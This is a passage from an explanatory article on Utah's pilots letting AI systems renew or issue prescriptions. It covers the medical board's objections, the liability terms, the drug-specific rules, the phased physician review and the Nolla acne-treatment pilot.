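Easier prescription renewals could benefit patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that researchers associate the failure to take prescribed medicine with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But people stop taking medicine for many reasons, including cost and side effects, so the number of deaths is a poor guide to how many lives easier renewals would save. The state could find out more by offering the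 service to a random half of eligible patients and comparing the two groups' gaps in medication, and eventually their hospital admissions, much as the Swedish screening trial compared interval cancers.

### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. The board advises the state on regulating doctors, but it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without this reassessment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

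The Office and the Division refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board then unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

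The state's reply was convincing about Phase One, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when patients will receive medicines that no doctor has approved. Public Citizen similarly warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians also opposes renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

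The Office's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. In its memorandum, the Office notes that clinics commonly process refill requests in a queue, with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. If a typical renewal gets only a quick look, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement. But nobody has compared the two directly, and the Office accepts that the patient's medical history matters most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles.

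At the board's June meeting, member James Sutton complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards explained that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a provider and does not cover autonomous use, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June. The board considered setting up a working group with the Office.

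### Records, liability and new rules

In May, the Office proposed several changes in its memorandum, including one about patients' electronic health records, which might have revealed the low potassium of the woman on chlorthalidone. The Office considered requiring either access to these records or a free telehealth appointment for renewal, but decided that this would exclude too many people who have no regular doctor. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend one of the two and record why a patient declined.

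The Office's main argument was that its list of drugs already excluded those for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. It describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposes new precautions for several other listed drugs:

- **Flecainide**, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, comes off the list.
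- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots, require questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results, and a physician visit at about 90 days.
- **Steroids** such as prednisone can't be renewed automatically for short courses, and long-term prednisone requires a physician visit at 60 days.
- **Chlorthalidone** requires a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

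These are prescriptive rules inside an agreement based on measurement and review. They make sense here because doctors already know how these drugs cause harm and which checks help prevent it. Waiting for bleeding or heart problems to show up in the monthly reports would needlessly put patients at risk.

The memorandum also dealt with liability. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum* as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Becker's had reported that the company carried malpractice insurance that held the AI to a physician's standard. Yet its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, the limit would normally have been $200.

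The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but these terms could have made a lawsuit worthless. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. Reading the company's legal documents was the right way to find this defect, because it did not appear in the performance data.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Under the agreement, Doctronic may not use the waiver for services outside its proposal, but it is expected to keep updating the AI. Schedule B does not require the system to return to Phase One after a major update, so a new model could be trusted on the basis of its predecessor's performance. Mello is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, where she may be able to pursue this concern.

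The slides for the board list the changes that followed: better access to records, clearer liability terms, clearer procedures for certain drugs, and the removal of one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed, possibly because another was removed later. The slides also report that an independent evaluation had begun, including a check of Doctronic's data, but give no results. That check matters because the state has otherwise relied on figures from the company it is supervising.

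### Ten months in Phase One

In October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo. The pilot was therefore still in Phase One, which was designed for 250 patients, about ten months after launch. Few people may have used the service, which would weaken the argument that Utah needs it. Alternatively, the Office may have kept Doctronic in Phase One until it was satisfied with the evidence, which would show that reaching 250 patients does not automatically move the pilot to the next phase.

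Doctronic's page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, describes phased oversight but states that a physician doesn't have to approve each renewal. That may be true in later phases, but not in Phase One.

The agreement's initial term ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to twelve months, but public accounts do not make clear whether the Office granted one.

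### Nolla and first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah adults an AI that can write new prescriptions for acne treatments, instead of only renewing those a doctor has chosen. HealthDay reports that patients scan their faces with a phone app and enter their medical history. The software then grades the acne and chooses among eight creams, gels and similar products.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
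|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Choose a first treatment for acne |
| Medicines | About 190, including heart drugs | Eight, all applied to the skin |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, because it must judge the condition from images and no doctor has already decided that the treatment suits the patient. But its mistakes should usually be milder, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It is therefore reasonable to review fewer patients in advance. The software might still mistake another skin condition for acne and delay the right treatment, and counting side effects would not reveal that.

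The protection provided by the first stage depends on the condition for leaving it. Suppose the condition is 95% agreement and no serious adverse events among the first 100 patients. A system with a true agreement rate of 91%, the rate for Doctronic's recommended renewals, would pass the agreement test about one time in ten. The absence of serious adverse events would suggest only that their true rate is below about 3%. A numerical condition would therefore stop many weak systems, but 100 patients are too few to show that a system is safe.

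The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. That physician has less reason to favour the company than its own doctors would. Two other companies that the Office approved in October, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written permission before reducing human oversight. August AI will refill existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy.

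Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the Office has also made agreements with two major health systems for future pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, identifies them as Intermountain and University of Utah Health. The board slides mention about 40 more proposals. Each new pilot will produce monthly reports, and the Office will have to read and question them for many companies at once while deciding which companies can operate with less review.
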